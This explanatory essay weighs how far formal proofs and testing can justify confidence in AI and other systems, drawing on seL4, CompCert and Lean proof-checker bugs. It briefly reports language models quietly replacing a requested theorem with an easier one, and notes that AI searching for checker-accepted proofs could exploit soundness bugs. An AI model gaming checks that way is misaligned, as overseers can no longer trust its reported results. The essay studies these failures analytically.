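# Formal proof, probabilistic guarantees and confidence in the behaviour of AI systems

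## What does it mean to prove something about an AI system?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as its designers intend. To verify a program, programmers treat it as a mathematical object, state the behaviour they want as a theorem about it, and prove the theorem. Most programmers instead check a program by running it on examples and looking at the results. *Formal Proof—Theory and Practice* (Harrison, 2008) dates the first correctness proof for a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) to 1967, when McCarthy and Painter wrote one for an invented machine with four instructions. The methods have since reached software that people use every day. *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (Chlipala, 2018) lists a verified C compiler, a verified operating-system kernel, and a tool that generates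 encryption code with proofs. Google's Chrome browser used this code for most of its secure connections.

Some AI safety researchers would like something similar for AI systems. What they could get depends on a few concepts from logic, which the example of a controller for two valves is enough to introduce.

### A controller for two valves

A tank has two inlet valves, A and B. The liquids behind them react violently if they flow in together, so the plant's engineer wants a controller that never has both valves open at once. Every second the controller receives one of five requests from an operator: open A, close A, open B, close B, or do nothing. Its program carries out every request to close a valve. It carries out a request to open a valve only if its own record shows the other valve shut, and otherwise it does nothing.

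Before the engineer can prove anything, she has to write down what she wants and what she is assuming. The specification formally states what the system must or must not do, which in this case is "at no second are both valves open". The world model formally describes the environment that the theorem assumes. In her world model, both valves start shut, exactly one request arrives each second, and a valve opens or shuts at once on command and never moves otherwise. The controller's record therefore always matches the valves.

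The proof takes a few lines. Both valves are shut at the start, so the specification holds then. If it holds at one second, it also holds at the next, whatever the request. A request to close a valve, or to do nothing, opens no valve. A request to open A has an effect only if B is shut, and B then stays shut for that second. The same reasoning applies to a request to open B. The specification therefore holds at every second.

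That argument is for human readers. A formal proof is stricter. It is a finite chain of steps from stated axioms to a conclusion, and a machine can check each step. Axioms are statements that a proof uses without proving them. Here they would include some basic arithmetic (for counting the seconds), a description of the program, and the world model. Every later line must follow from earlier lines by a rule from a fixed list, such as the rule that "q" follows from "p" and "if p then q". The mathematician Hales stresses in *Formal Proof* that such a proof never relies on intuition to fill in a missing step, even a routine one. This makes formal proofs laborious. Hales estimated that formalising one printed page of textbook mathematics takes about a week of human labour.

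A formal proof can be checked by a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. The check does not depend on what the proof is about. HOL Light, a system that Harrison developed, has ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. According to Hales, the code that enforces them runs to fewer than 500 lines, which is short enough for a careful person to read. Careful readers can still miss bugs, and Hales reports three to five in each of the other leading systems over 15 to 20 years of use. Although checking an existing proof is mechanical, Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every statement of standard logic, whether a proof of it exists.

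### What the theorem covers and what it leaves out

The valve theorem covers every sequence of requests that the world model allows. Twenty seconds of operation allow 5<sup>20</sup> sequences, about 95 trillion, and testing them all at a million a second would take three years. The proof instead checks a single second, in which three permitted valve positions and five possible requests make fifteen cases. Those fifteen cases are enough to prove the theorem for runs of any length. Without such an argument, a long record of successes can mislead. Harrison recalls that Fermat conjectured that every number of the form 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> + 1 is prime because the numbers for n = 0 to 4 are, but the number for n = 5 is divisible by 641.

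The theorem covers only what the model describes. Suppose valve B sticks open. The operator asks for B to close, and the controller sends the command and records B as shut. A second later the operator asks for A to open, and both liquids flow in. The theorem is still true, because it assumes that valves shut on command.

Or suppose that every valve works perfectly, and the operator opens A and goes home. The tank overflows. At no second were both valves open, so the specification held all night, but nobody had written down that the tank must not overflow. (A controller that never opened either valve would satisfy the specification too, and would be useless.)

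Harrison distinguishes four levels: the actual system, a mathematical model of it, a mathematical specification, and the actual requirements. Proof connects the model to the specification. The stuck valve falls in the gap between the system and its model, and the flood falls in the gap between the specification and what the engineer required. Harrison also points out that testing has gaps. For example, Intel discovered a notorious division error in its Pentium chip while using the faulty chip as the standard for testing the next generation.

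*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) describes a real case from cryptography. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption scheme could also efficiently factor a certain large number into primes, which mathematicians assume, but have not proved, is infeasible. Soon afterwards Ron Rivest pointed out that the scheme would be much easier to break for an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's theorem was still true, but it did not cover such an attacker.

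Chlipala argues that, for one large class of dangers, leaving a danger out of the specification is a milder problem than it looks. For example, one could prove that a program for finding the shortest route on a map does return the shortest route, that it returns some route, or only that it returns a list of places on the map. If the program has a buffer overflow, a bug that lets an attacker write past the end of a block of memory and take control, all three theorems are false. Proving even the weakest one therefore rules out the bug, although the specification doesn't mention memory or attackers.

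This is a good argument about harms that work by breaking the program, but in the flood the controller did exactly what its author wrote. The LessWrong page of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* draws the same distinction more harshly. Beyond securing software against attack, showing that it is no threat to anything else requires "first knowing and encoding in the proofs" all the ways its actions might do damage elsewhere. Even security proofs can miss a danger that their specifications leave out. Chlipala's own example is the Spectre and Meltdown attacks on processors, which leak secrets through the timing of operations. The usual specifications did not cover timing.

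### Arithmetic, and proofs about proofs

The valve argument moved from "each second to the next" to "for ever" by induction, an axiom of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Cockburn, 2013) lists Peano's original five axioms. Zero is a number. Every number has a next number. Zero does not come next after any number. Two numbers with the same next number are the same number. The fifth axiom is induction: if something holds of zero, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then it holds of every number. The modern version adds rules for addition and multiplication, and restricts induction to properties expressible in the language of arithmetic.

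Nobody can prove the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) from nothing. They follow from set theory, but set theory has axioms too. Scientific American's *Proofs and Guarantees* explains that people accept PA either because its axioms seem self-evident or because they have the right consequences, much as physicists accept quantum mechanics.

A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true. Few mathematicians doubt that Peano arithmetic is sound, but its soundness concerns only numbers. Once the engineer adds her world model to the axioms, the enlarged system is sound about her plant only if the valves behave as she described them, which logic alone cannot establish.

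PA is also strong enough to describe proofs, including its own, which matters a good deal for AI. A proof is a piece of text, and a fixed mechanical routine can turn any text into a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* describes one such routine that follows the logician Kurt Gödel's. Harrison suggests a cruder one, which reads the standard computer codes for the characters as digits in base 256, so that the formula "0=0" becomes 3,161,392. Once proofs and formulas are numbers, "m is a valid proof of n" expresses a relation between two numbers, just as "m is divisible by n" does, and PA can express it. So "PA proves this formula" is itself a statement in the language of PA.

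A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the classic result that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Because every sound system is consistent, PA cannot prove its own soundness either.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When somebody calls the valve controller "guaranteed safe", they might mean any of the following.

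- If the world model is right, the two valves are never open together.
- If the valves behave as in the world model except that, with probability at most 1 in 10,000, one of them sticks at some time during the year, then the probability that both are open at some time during the year is at most 1 in 10,000.
- The engineer is 99.5% sure that the two valves will not be open together this year.

The 1-in-10,000 claim is a probabilistic guarantee, meaning a claim that failure has at most a stated probability, usually written ε, under stated assumptions. The proof here is easy. The earlier theorem shows that the valves are never open together as long as no valve sticks, so they can be open together only in a year when one does. A proof checker can verify this argument as readily as it verifies the theorem that rules out failure altogether, but it cannot verify that valves of this make stick so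 rarely, since that figure came from somebody's measurements or guess.

The engineer's 99.5% is a credence, the probability that a person or agent assigns to a claim. People can assign credences to a theorem's assumptions as well as to the behaviour of valves. Her credence is not conditional on those assumptions, so it has to allow for a wrong world model, a mistake in the proof, and an operator interfering with the valves. Suppose she accepts the probabilistic guarantee, but thinks there is a 2% chance that its assumptions are wrong in some way that matters, and that in a quarter of those cases both valves would open. Her probability of failure is then about 0.5%, some fifty times the figure in the theorem, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the assumptions are wrong. If she learns tomorrow that the manufacturer has recalled a batch of valves, her credence should fall, even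 though the theorem has not changed.

Ordinary use of the word "guarantee" blurs these distinctions. A toaster also comes with a guarantee, as Scientific American observes, but that is only a promise to repair or replace it.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that advocates of guaranteed-safe AI mostly believe proofs can secure a failure rate of zero for complex AI software operating in the physical world, rather than just an estimate of the rate. It says that a guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce a dangerous pathogen is much more interesting than an estimate that it will do so 1% of the time. That seems right, but a proved bound of one in a billion would also be very interesting if its assumptions deserved belief. Either guarantee is only as credible as the world model it assumes.

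### Why the question arose for AI

The engineer can read her controller's whole program, and she knows the five requests it will ever receive. Neither is true of most current AI systems. Many are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings that a training process adjusts, rather than a person writing them. The definitions above still apply, but the description of the program becomes enormous, and the world model has to include whatever the system might encounter or affect.

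It is also impossible to test such a system in every situation it will meet. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, from the British public research funding agency ARIA, argues that empirical testing will not be reliable enough to certify AI systems, because they may anticipate and exploit situations beyond human experience. It presents mathematical proof as a neglected alternative. ARIA also expects that people will eventually build world models that capture the physical and social phenomena on which human flourishing depends. This is a very large bet, since every kind of harm would have to be written down in those models in advance.

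The other reason is that an AI system might rewrite itself or build another. MIRI wanted proofs for self-improving AI because the stakes were so high, but it denied that proofs could give certainty, since the specification might miss something people care about and the reasoning might contain an error. It also expected "friendliness" to be much harder to specify than the safety of an ordinary machine, because the task involves a good deal of philosophy. Self-improving AI is less speculative now than it was in 2013. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted on his weblog that OpenAI had published an account of how its research team uses coding agents, and had discussed this use in terms of recursive self-improvement.

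Tests on a system's current version are weak evidence about a version that does not exist yet. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* asks how an agent could trust that the agents it builds, and the agents those build in turn, will keep goals similar to its own. One natural answer is that the original agent should prove that whatever its descendants conclude will be true. If all the agents reason from the same axioms, this requires a formal system to prove its own soundness.

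## How much does a proof raise confidence that a system will behave as intended?

Proving things about an agent's descendants is worthwhile only if a proof about an ordinary machine already justifies considerable confidence in that machine. The engineer with the two valves had a proved bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of failure, but she still estimated that chance at about 0.5% because the theorem's assumptions might be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the general form of her calculation. It discusses catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth, but the formula applies to any argument that a system is safe.

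### A bound of one in a billion

Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is really the chance of disaster on the condition that the report's argument is sound, meaning here that nothing in it is mistaken, including what it assumes about the world. Readers want the chance of disaster without that condition, which is

P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | flawed) × P(flawed)

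where the vertical bar means "given that". Take a system with a proved failure bound of 10<sup>−9</sup>, or one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed the system fails with probability 0.1. Then

P(failure) = 10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 10<sup>−4</sup>

That is one in 10,000, or 100,000 times the proved figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Tightening the bound from one in a billion to one in a trillion would lower the total by about one part in 100,000, and even a proof that failure is impossible would leave it at one in 10,000. But halving the chance of a flaw would halve the total. If the system did fail, the odds would be about 100,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed, rather than that a one-in-a-billion event had happened.

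Ord and colleagues use milder numbers in their own example. They put both the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a thousand, which raises the estimated chance of disaster from one in a billion to just over one in a million.

The same arithmetic gives a rough measure of what a proof adds. If the engineers would have put the chance of failure at 1 in 10 without a proof, and a flawed proof leaves them no better off, then the proof lowers their estimate to 1 in 10,000. The estimate falls by a factor of a thousand, which is one divided by the chance of a flaw. The billion in the theorem has almost no effect on the result. A factor of a thousand is still a large improvement, but a proof can add less than this if it persuades people to stop testing.

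If an argument is flawed, the true risk could be higher or lower than the report's figure. For middling probabilities, both are real possibilities, but there is almost no room below one in a billion, so practically any other value is higher. No argument is ever certain to be free of flaws, but Ord and colleagues argue that adding a second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million, and the chance of failure in the example drops to about one in ten million.

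The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider combined two arguments that rest on different physics. The first was that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. The second was that, even if they did not, the long lives of certain stars limit how fast such black holes could consume the Earth. Two teams who prove the same theorem about a valve controller can catch each other's reasoning errors, but if both took the specification and the world model from the same engineer, they share her mistakes.

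### How often are arguments flawed?

Ord and colleagues base their figure of one in a thousand on retractions of scientific papers. In a large database of biomedical research, journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite the rate at which hospital staff get drug doses wrong, about 1–2%, as evidence of how often people make mistakes in simple calculations that they are trying hard to get right.

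Error rates in biomedical papers and drug charts are a poor guide to error rates in mathematical proofs. Nobody seems to have measured the error rate in published mathematics properly, and Gwern admits that *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* relies on anecdotes. In one, Ralph Boas, who edited a journal of reviews of mathematical papers, reportedly said that most of the new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. In another, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's errors for an edition of his collected papers. She repaired every paper but one without major changes to the theorems.

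So wrong proofs seem to be common and false theorems much rarer. That matters for the formula, because a wrong proof of a true theorem does no harm. Flawed safety arguments sometimes reach true conclusions too. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety report. The report had relied on the Earth's survival so far, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however rare such planets were. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

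If a proof that a large program is free of bugs turns out to be wrong, the claim is probably false too, because anyone who knows programs would expect a large one to have bugs. Flawed proofs in mathematics are more likely to have true conclusions, because mathematicians usually try to prove things they already have good reasons to believe.

### Wrong proof, wrong specification, wrong world model

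Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and estimate the reliability of each separately. For a verified system, it is more useful to ask whether the proof, the specification or the world model is wrong. The proof corresponds to their calculations, and the world model corresponds to their theory and model together. They have no equivalent of the specification, presumably because people agree on what counts as the destruction of the Earth.

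The table below gives invented figures for a proof that people have read and checked, and for one that a proof checker has accepted. Each flaw leads to failure with probability 0.1, and no two flaws occur together.

| What is wrong | Chance, if people checked the proof | Adds to P(failure) | Chance, if a machine checked the proof | Adds to P(failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof | 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000001 |
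| The specification | 1 in 2,000 | 0.00005 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.00005 |
| The world model | 1 in 2,000 | 0.00005 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.00005 |
| Total | | 0.0011 | | 0.000101 |

When people check the proof, errors in it account for most of the risk that the system won't behave as intended. Machine checking cuts the total risk by a factor of about eleven, and proof errors then account for only 1% of what remains. A perfect proof checker would barely reduce the risk further, because the rest comes from the specification and the world model.

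The table probably understates this, since it uses the same 0.1 for every kind of flaw. In computer security, attackers are looking for the flaw. If the world model leaves out something they can do, and they find it, failure is close to certain.

MIRI's cases from cryptography include all of these flaws. The clearest example of a wrong proof is the security proof for OMS, a digital signature scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. The proof of one theorem, only four pages long, contained an error that nobody had noticed. A proof checker would have rejected it, so this case supports the use of formal proof.

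It would not have helped with the other cases. Rabin's theorem did not cover attackers who could choose a message for the user to decrypt. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA encryption by studying the error messages it returned after failed attacks. Other attackers measure the electricity a computer uses, or the radiation it gives off, while it encrypts. These are called side-channel attacks, and security proofs usually ignore them. In the terms used here, the world model was wrong in these cases, though one could equally blame the specification for not requiring secrecy against such attackers.

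MIRI concluded that a self-improving AI might work if people prove it correct, and definitely won't work if they don't. The cases support the first claim but not the second, which would require evidence about how self-improving AIs behave without such a proof. In 2013 there were none to observe.

### What happened to verified systems

The best way to find out where flaws lie is to look at systems that people have verified. The seL4 kernel is perhaps the most famous. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 a team proved that seL4's code does what its specification requires. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) describes the team's later proof that seL4 prevents unwanted flows of information between groups of programs that do not trust each other. This proof took 3.5 person-years, and the team completed it in November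 2012.

The paper reporting the theorem warned that the proof might still hold if a processor had extra storage that the kernel never read and failed to clear. Within a month of the team writing this, Anna Lyons discovered that seL4 had this flaw on the type of processor for which they had verified it. When the kernel switched from one program to another, it left a small piece of the processor's state uncleared, and one program could conceivably have used this to signal to another. The proof was correct, but the model of the hardware had omitted that piece of state because the kernel made no use of it.

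Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Software Security*, adds that the Spectre attack violated seL4's verified property five years after the proof. This slightly overstates the failure, because the theorem covered leaks through stored data but not through timing, as Murray and van Oorschot make clear. Still, the distinction would not have helped anyone who relied on seL4 to keep secrets.

The verified C compiler CompCert is the standard success story. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested compilers on randomly generated programs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post about a more recent test, reports that Yang's team found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages but did find some in its unverified front end. Finding none in the verified stages was a strong result, because random testing has exposed thousands of bugs in ordinary compilers.

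Böhme describes later work in which Kang and colleagues found bugs in parts of CompCert that did have proofs. One bug had survived because the specification was incomplete. Another depended on an axiom that was false of the real system, and an attacker could exploit the bug to make the compiled program compute something different from what the source code implied. CompCert's theorem also did not cover a case in which a programmer compiles a program from several separate files.

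Similar problems have affected Sancus and VRASED, two hardware designs for small processors that shield sensitive code from everything else running on the chip. Their developers had called them provably secure. Böhme reports that Bognar and colleagues identified nine assumptions behind those claims and showed how to attack the designs by violating each one. One assumption was that all the components used encryption keys of the same size. The team also listed seven things an attacker could do that the formal models did not include.

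The most systematic study is of distributed systems, in which several computers have to stay in agreement even when messages go missing or machines crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, many with serious consequences such as crashing servers.

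The location of the bugs is more interesting than their number. According to a passage quoted by Faria (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim layer", the code connecting the verified program to the rest of the machine. The team spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, but found none.

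The MIT lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain how this can happen. A verified program still needs an unverified operating system to send its messages, and its developers need unverified tools to check the proof. The specification may also be too weak, for instance by leaving open whether a request can take effect twice.

Fonseca's team contrasted the absence of protocol bugs in the verified distributed systems it studied with the many known in unverified ones. Jones (2017), in a reply under the same title, objected that verified systems should be compared with systems built with the same resources but other techniques. The objection is reasonable, because verified systems usually receive years of attention from experts, which may explain some of their reliability.

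A test from 2026 reached much the same result as Fonseca's with a program that AI agents wrote. The program, lean-zip, compresses files and restores them. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), Kim Morrison produced it with the AI system Claude Code in about 660 sessions over two months. Its main theorem says that compressing and then decompressing any data below about a gigabyte returns the original exactly. (On its own this would also be true of a program that did nothing to the data, but the library has other proofs about the compression method.)

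In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger describes removing the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, to hide that the code was verified, and setting another AI agent to attack it. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the code on some 105 million inputs generated to make it fail. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which had no theorems. It also found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program depends.

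The formula requires the probability of a flaw, and none of these studies gives it. They count bugs that people found by searching, not failures per year of use. They do suggest that one in a thousand is too low for a large system. Murray and van Oorschot consider it naive to expect every assumption behind a large verification effort to hold in practice. If they are right, P(flawed) is close to 1, and confidence in the system depends on how likely it is to fail when some of the assumptions are false. They ask whether a proof loses all its value when one assumption from a long list fails. They expect that it doesn't, but they know of no way to measure what remains.

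### When the proof checker is wrong

If a machine has checked the proof, the risk of a wrong proof is the risk of a bug in the proof checker. Lean, which is both a programming language and a system for writing and checking proofs, had such a bug. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July explain that it could make the checker accept a proof of a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the bug could be used to prove any statement. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. It could be exploited only if a malicious program ran alongside the checker, and such a program already had easier ways to get a false proof accepted.

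The next bug was more serious, because it defeated the precautions that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from dishonest sources. They fixed it on 28 July (Lean, 2026). According to their post-mortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had used AI assistance to produce a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it.

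In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three using the company's internal models. That makes five in under two months. Hales, by comparison, reported three to five bugs in each of several older systems over 15 to 20 years. People are now searching with much better tools, so the faster rate doesn't show that Lean is a worse system, and the developers can fix each bug once it is found.

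These bugs matter very little for an honest mathematician. According to Lean, the three from September need a deliberately constructed input. The bugs matter more if the proof comes from something that searches for any text the checker will accept, as a capable AI system might. The chance of a wrong proof then depends on whether the search can find a bug, not on how often people make mistakes.

The same distinction affects whether independent arguments multiply confidence. Lean users can run a second, separately written checker called nanoda, which did not have the bug from 28 July. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Nanoda also accepted the false proof behind one of the September bugs. If each checker wrongly accepts one honest proof in a thousand, both might do so one time in a million, but that calculation does not apply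 to a proof written by someone who knows both bugs.

A bug outside the checker can also let a false theorem through. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, shortly after Anthropic announced a real one of 13 million lines. The short proof uses a function that cuts a piece out of a text. When the piece starts at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The proof combines the two results to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one.

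A careful reader could have caught it, because Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and here the list included an extra one that amounts to trusting the compiler. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes a problem that such a list would not reveal. Language models sometimes replace the statement they were asked to prove with an easier one and prove that instead. The checker correctly accepts the proof, but the proof does not establish the original statement.

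### Guarantee or evidence of understanding?

Murray and van Oorschot begin with the gap between a theorem's model of a system and the real system. Proofs about software normally assume that only writing to a memory cell can change its contents. Their example is row-hammer, an attack that changes one cell by repeatedly accessing others. It makes the systems less secure even though the theorems about them remain true.

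A proof can still serve as a qualified guarantee, which holds as long as the model matches the real system in the respects that matter. It is mainly useful for narrowing down what people need to check. Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4, said that the proof took 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", so that an auditor could concentrate on the assumptions. A company might also buy a verified product to limit its legal liability, even if nobody there believes the guarantee. Many people expect more than a qualified guarantee. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free".

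They are wary of going further and putting a probability on the assumptions, because there is seldom enough data to check it. This is a fair criticism of the worked example's figure of one in 10,000, or of any other specific figure, but it doesn't justify the figure of one in a billion. Ord and colleagues also think that accurate values can't be obtained, and claim only that crude estimates are enough to change how people should interpret a very small probability.

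A proof can also have drawbacks for the system. seL4's theorem about information flow holds only if users switch off interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond, and many users cannot accept that. The team also added a scheduling component for the proof, which might leak information through timing. Two cryptographers altered WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, to send an extra message so that they could prove it secure. Their proof applies to the altered protocol and does not establish whether the original is secure.

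Murray and van Oorschot quote Jonathan Shapiro, who had no doubt that working on proofs produces more robust code, but reported a general view that the robustness comes much more from having to understand the problem rigorously than from finishing the proof. If so, an unfinished proof should improve the code almost as much as a finished one, even though it guarantees nothing.

There is good evidence that people learn about a system by trying to prove things about it. Gavin Lowe used formal methods to find an attack on a well-known protocol for establishing identity over a network, about 17 years after the protocol was published. Often just building the formal model is enough to expose a flaw. The seL4 leak is another example. The team had to work out exactly what their theorem did not cover, and they described the leak in general terms before Lyons found it. They then used proof to search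 a detailed model of the processor for other state that the kernel should clear, mainly to be confident that they had missed none.

But understanding does not seem to be all that matters, because it makes a large difference whether the theorem covers a given piece of code. Fonseca's team found bugs in the code around the verified protocols but none in the protocols themselves. In CompCert, random testing found faults in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisers. The people who built these systems were presumably about as able when they wrote the unverified parts.

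A defender of Shapiro's view could reply that people understand best the parts they have had to prove, so the parts they understand are also the parts with a guarantee. The lean-zip test comes close to separating understanding from guarantee, since AI agents did most of the proving and no person needed to follow each step, yet the verified code withstood the test. But this is only one program, and the test mostly looked for memory errors, which Lean itself does a lot to prevent. The evidence would be better if the attacking agent had spent those 105 million runs looking for files that were changed by being compressed and decompressed.

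The guarantee view explains the pattern of bugs better, at least within what people have proved. Understanding matters more at the limits of the proof, because it is how people notice that a specification is too weak or that a model leaves out part of a processor. Once a machine checks the proofs, these flaws account for most of the remaining risk. That risk therefore depends on how well somebody understood the system, even when the proof is valuable as a guarantee.

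This has a practical consequence now that AI systems write proofs. In July 2025 engineers at Category Labs, a blockchain software company, spent four person-weeks proving by hand that any transaction their design accepts can pay its fees when it is carried out. Category Labs estimates in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* that AI agents could now do more than 95% of the proof and bring the human effort below one week. The guarantee would be the same, but people would spend at least three fewer person-weeks thinking about the design. Someone would still have to read the theorem to check that it expresses the intended property, which can be slow even for an expert. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week to understand the statement of seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

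## How small a failure rate can testing establish?

The valve engineer assumed in her probabilistic guarantee that the chance of either valve sticking during the year was at most 1 in 10,000. She could try to establish this figure by testing many pairs of valves for a year each. If no valve sticks, how many pairs does she need?

### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial fails with the same probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row succeed is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A long run of successes would be surprising if p were high, so it is evidence that p is low. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

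(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. The engineer needs 30,000 pairs of valves. If one pair fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and she needs 47,000 pairs.

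The 95% means that if the failure rate were above 3/n, the valves would have passed every test less than one time in twenty. It does not measure how confident she is that the rate is below 3/n, which also depends on what she believed about the valves beforehand.

For a machine that runs continuously, we count hours of operation instead of trials. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to establish that rate by testing.

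A target this strict is defensible. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. Their figures imply that the fleet would fly about 100 million hours. Even if every aircraft retired without an accident, that would be only a thirtieth of the flying time needed to show that the system met the target.

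### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> per ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Testing faster than real time also helps if a system rarely receives an input. If one input arrives each day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a single copy to fail drops to 1.3 years. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests of that length would save no time.

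Programmers also fix the bugs they find, so a program should become more reliable during testing, and one could extrapolate from the trend. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to below 0.001 after six. On the fitted trend, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take over 300,000 years of testing to appear. The wait grows because testing tends to find the frequent bugs first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

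Another idea is to have three teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

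Testing works well for more modest targets. British guidelines for nuclear power, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Establishing that rate takes only 30,000 trials without a failure.

### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini represent this knowledge as a probability distribution over the failure rate, which Bayes' theorem then updates on the test results. Consider an observer who starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely, and then sees t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure. The observer's probability that the system will survive another t hours is

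t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

So there is an even chance that it will last as long again as it already has. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion clean hours. (This observer's credence that the rate is below 3/t<sub>0</sub> is also 95%, so here the rule of three does yield a credence. Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is unrealistic.)

An observer who starts with a more favourable opinion of a system needs less testing, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the testing then adds little confidence. In one of their examples, an observer can test a system for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of surviving a million. The observer must already give it a 46% chance before the test, because a thousand hours without failure raise the estimate by only four percentage points.

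Such a strong opinion needs justification. If a company has used the same method on n earlier products and all of them met the standard, an observer who began in ignorance should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it. After ten successes, the chance that the next product falls short is 1 in 12. Combining a good track record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini don't expect a dramatic improvement.

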